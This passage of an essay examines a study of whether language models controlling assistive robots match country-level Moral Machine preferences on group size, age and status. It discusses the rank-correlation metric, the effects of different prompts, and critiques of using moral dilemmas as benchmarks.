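|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 90 | 95 | 80 | 70 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
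| Model 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Model 3 helps the larger group every time in all four languages. Its answers all match the majority in every country, but all six pairs are tied, so τ is 0. Model 4 nearly always helps the smaller group, against the majority in every country, yet it has a perfect τ of 1.

Ng and Kasneci know that τ has this property. They write that a culture-blind model is not necessarily wrong, and they use separate categories for models that, like Model 4, lean away from the majority. They criticize models like Model 3 for treating Japan exactly like the United States, although Japanese respondents were more willing to spare the smaller group.

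This may not be a fault. If 69 per cent of Japanese choices favour the larger group, it doesn't follow that a robot in Japan should help the larger group 69 per cent of the time. That would be a weighted lottery, which some philosophers defend, but a nursing home that wanted one would presumably set it up on purpose and tell the residents. A home that had decided to help the larger group would want the robot to do so every time.

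Small differences between languages also count as much as large ones. Suppose a model would help the larger group 98 per cent of the time in both English and Japanese. In two batches of 100 answers, the totals would differ by chance about four times in five, and the pair would then count as right or wrong instead of tied. These chance differences should cancel out over many pairs and have little effect on the overall τ, but they make the results for any one scenario unreliable.

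### What the models chose

Across all 864 pairs, τ was +0.086. Right pairs outnumbered wrong ones by only about 74, so the models' answers were only weakly related to the order of the countries.

Ng and Kasneci also looked at each country separately. They divide the answers into 576 *cells*, each containing one model's 100 answers to one scenario in one language with one style of prompt. A cell follows the scores for a country if, when that country is paired with each of the other three, more pairs are in the right order than in the wrong order.

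| Model | Overall τ | Group-size cells that follow the scores | Age cells | Status cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.009 | 8.3% | 27.1% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek | −0.051 | 27.1% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| Mistral Large | +0.315 | 45.8% | 85.4% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | +0.069 | 68.8% | 27.1% | 39.6% |

On group size, Ng and Kasneci report identical output across the four countries in 93 of 192 cells (48.4 per cent), including 40 of 48 for GPT-4o. Most of these cells resemble Model 3, with the robot helping the larger group in every run. The true share must be slightly lower, because such cells come in groups of four and 93 is not a multiple of four. In the remaining cases, a country was ordered correctly relative to one of the others, incorrectly relative to another, and tied with the third.

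The models were most uniform when the danger was physical. The share of uniform cells was 23 per cent for the dementia sessions, 53 per cent for the choice between tutoring five failing students and tutoring two, and 69 per cent for the smoke-filled hotel, with three wheelchair users in one corridor and one in the other. This makes some sense, since lung damage is worse than a bad night and people may care more about numbers when the harm is serious. But the settings and group sizes also differed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of danger.

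A habit of choosing the first option could also explain part of the preference for larger groups, because the larger group always came first. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by subtracting five or ten percentage points from every result. The overall τ barely changed, but it could hardly have changed, because subtracting the same amount from every country leaves them in the same order. A better check is to swap the options, as Jin and colleagues did. The habit can't explain everything, though, because in 64 of the 302 cells where the model gave the same answer all 100 times, that answer was B.

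The models disagreed most about age. Mistral Large followed the scores in 41 of its 48 cells, while GPT-4o and Gemini did so in 13 each. A company that puts robots in family homes might therefore influence how those robots treat grandparents just by choosing one model over another.

The effect of age also varied by scenario. In Chinese, the models strongly favoured the autistic child over the grandparent with dementia in 14 of 16 cells. At the government kiosk, they more often helped the older applicant in 13 of 16. One of these applicants is recovering from an accident and the other has a condition that will get worse, so the models may have been responding to need rather than age. There is no way to tell with only one scenario for each feature in each setting.

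GPT-4o's answers about status were especially inconsistent. In nine of 16 cells, it gave the rehabilitation session to the homeless patient rather than the chief executive in every run. But when a ticket machine could spare either a celebrity or an ordinary traveller a day's delay, there were 14 of 16 cells in which GPT-4o helped the celebrity in every run. A chief executive can probably pay for treatment elsewhere, which is a good reason to put the homeless patient first, but a good reason for putting the celebrity first is harder to find.

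Ng and Kasneci conclude that the models do nearly twice as well for English and Spanish as for Chinese and Japanese. They count 30.5 per cent of cells for English and 31.9 for Spanish, against 18.8 for Chinese and 17.3 for Japanese. A cell counts only if it both follows the scores and leans towards the option that most people in the country favour. Without the second condition, the figures are 39 per cent for English, 40 for Spanish, 37 for Chinese and 44 for Japanese.

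The models often adjusted for the weaker preferences in China and Japan, but they went too far and favoured the other side. Mistral Large did this in about half of the cells in which it followed the scores. Japan's preference for helping the larger group is comparatively weak, but a Japanese user might reasonably prefer a model that always helped the larger group to one that overcorrected by mostly helping the smaller group.

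### The effect of prompts

The simplest prompt described the scenario without naming a country, so a model that received it in Spanish couldn't know that it should match Mexico rather than Spain, which is in a different group of countries in the Moral Machine results. With this prompt, τ was about +0.05. A second prompt told the model where the robot was and that its decisions should typically reflect local values. But τ stayed the same, so naming the country doesn't seem to have helped.

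The third prompt added an instruction to think step by step. This reduced the share of cells with 100 identical answers to 27 per cent, from 59 per cent with the simplest prompt. But the more varied answers did not distinguish between the countries any better, as τ fell to −0.08.

Only the fourth prompt, which added examples of local preferences, clearly raised τ, to +0.32. A hint might be that people in a country often put the many first but sometimes help the few when their needs are urgent. Ng and Kasneci based these hints on the same country scores that they used to judge the answers, so one would expect an improvement. They argue that the prompt did not simply give the answers away, because its effects were so uneven. For example, GPT-4o's τ was no better than with the simplest prompt. That shows GPT-4o failed to use the hints, but the other models may still have relied on them.

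The effects also differed between features. Compared with the simplest prompt, the share of cells that followed the scores rose from 31 to 81 per cent for status and from 33 to 63 per cent for age, but fell from 46 to 25 per cent for group size. Being told that people tend to favour larger groups may have led the models to help the larger group every time, which produces ties. Ng and Kasneci point out that long prompts and long reasoning are impractical for a robot in conversation, so they see the fourth prompt more as a way to study models than as a remedy.

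### Whether fatal choices can be a yardstick

The country scores come from choices about who should die, but the robot scenarios are about who should wait or go without. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge this "portability trap", assuming that a tool made for one social setting will work in another.

Ng and Kasneci argue that in both a car crash and a nursing home, a machine must set priorities because it cannot protect or help everyone, and when the harms on each side are similar, the choice depends on features such as age. They also assume only that the order of the countries carries over from one setting to the other. Mexicans may favour the young less in a nursing home than in a car crash, but the test works as long as they still favour the young more than Japanese people do. Ng and Kasneci expect the order to hold because differences between countries may reflect lasting attitudes, such as respect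 for older people, but they admit that they cannot verify that it does.

The assumption is more modest than copying the Moral Machine's percentages, but it could still be wrong. Suppose people in one country strongly favour the young in a crash because the young have more years to lose, while people in another favour them less strongly, because they feel protective of children in general. Missing a ten-minute therapy session doesn't shorten anyone's life, so the first country's preference might disappear while the second's remained, which would reverse the order of the two countries.

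Researchers could check by asking people in the four countries about the nine scenarios. Countries differ by modest amounts, so researchers would need about 1,250 people in each country to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 70 and 75 per cent.

Some of the findings matter whether or not the standard is sound. In the American status scenarios, DeepSeek helped the person of higher status in about 3 per cent of runs and Gemini in about 90 per cent. Two hospitals in the same city could buy similar robots, one of which nearly always helped a homeless patient before a chief executive while the other usually did the reverse. Neither hospital would have chosen its robot's policy, and patients would have no way of knowing about it.

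### Whether dilemmas make good tests

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, LaCroix (2022) objects to any use of dilemmas as benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of data and a way to score a system's performance on it. A program that recognises pictures can be right or wrong about whether a picture shows an apple, but for a driving dilemma, researchers use the public's average answer in place of the right one, so the score measures agreement with the people surveyed.

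LaCroix argues that treating a particular answer to a dilemma as a pass is a category mistake, because a dilemma has no right answer by design. Philosophers use dilemmas to study people's reactions, changing the details of a case to see when the reactions change and then looking for an explanation, as Foot did with the tram driver and the judge.

Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might reply that public acceptance is the best standard available. LaCroix grants this, but objects that researchers often believe they are measuring more than public acceptance. LaCroix also worries that a company could call its car ethical because it did well on trolley problems.

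The January 2026 study of model size is open to this objection, because it treats closeness to the average human answers as a sign of better moral judgement. The human effect for status is about 0.3. A model that matched people on everything else but treated executives and homeless people alike would therefore be about 0.3 away from human preferences, and would rank below a model that also favoured executives as much as people did.

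Ng and Kasneci are more careful, describing the country scores as a record of what people tend to prefer and stating that robots need not follow them. Jin and colleagues include a similar warning about their own data. But Ng and Kasneci also sort their cells into seven categories, from "calibrated" (the best) to "non-tracking rigidity" (the most severe failure), and readers could easily take these labels as verdicts on a model's ethics.

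LaCroix goes too far in claiming that dilemmas never have right answers. Foot thought it obvious that the tram driver should steer towards the one person rather than the five, and her argument depends on that judgment. A dilemma can reveal a fault even when people disagree about the answer. For example, a robot that helps whichever patient the prompt mentions first is unreliable on any view of ethics.

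Another problem is that the models had only two answers to choose from. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) took 307 two-answer dilemmas and added two more answers to each, a compromise and an option that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the new answers about 61 per cent of the time, but rarely when someone's safety was at stake. Fifteen language models chose one 41 per cent of the time when a person had written the new answers and 82 per cent when GPT-5 had. The comparison is rough because the two sets of answers belonged to different dilemmas, but people's choices hardly differed between the two sets.

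Ng and Kasneci's results show whom the models favour when they must favour someone, but a real robot would often have other options. In their prompts, the companion robot could not give the child and the grandparent five minutes each. The prompts did not offer a random choice either. When choosing between kidney patients, the newer models that Hosseini and colleagues tested usually took that option, while the older models that Dickerson and colleagues tested rarely did.

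### Local preferences about status

If robots followed the country scores, one in Mexico would put a chief executive ahead of a homeless patient more readily than one in Japan would. Ng and Kasneci do not recommend this, and write that local preferences may conflict with people's rights or with anti-discrimination laws. They would leave companies and regulators to decide when to impose the same limits everywhere, when to adapt to local preferences and when to require a human decision.

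The limit on using social status should probably be the same everywhere. When surveys offered equal treatment as an option, it was the most common answer about status, so the country scores measure a preference that many people apparently don't want machines to act on. Homeless people, who would lose most if machines did act on it, were presumably also rare among the website's visitors.

*AllotNet* (2026), a paper on deciding who gets humanitarian aid first, argues that a rule written in code should reflect the judgement of many cultures, not just the preference of whoever wrote it. Under its proposal, the machine carries out the rule while a person judges. Drawing on many cultures protects well against one programmer's prejudices, but less well against a prejudice the cultures share. For example, in all 130 countries in the Moral Machine data, respondents on average favoured people of higher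 status.

A robot has more reason to follow local customs on matters such as the order in which a family serves its meals. But even then a national average is a poor guide, because a home robot can follow its household's instructions. If a Japanese family puts its children first, its robot should not put the grandparents first because of how other people in Japan answered questions about car crashes. A ticket machine in a railway station cannot consult all its users, so its operator needs a rule that travellers can know in advance, such as helping whoever arrived first or whoever has the most urgent connection.
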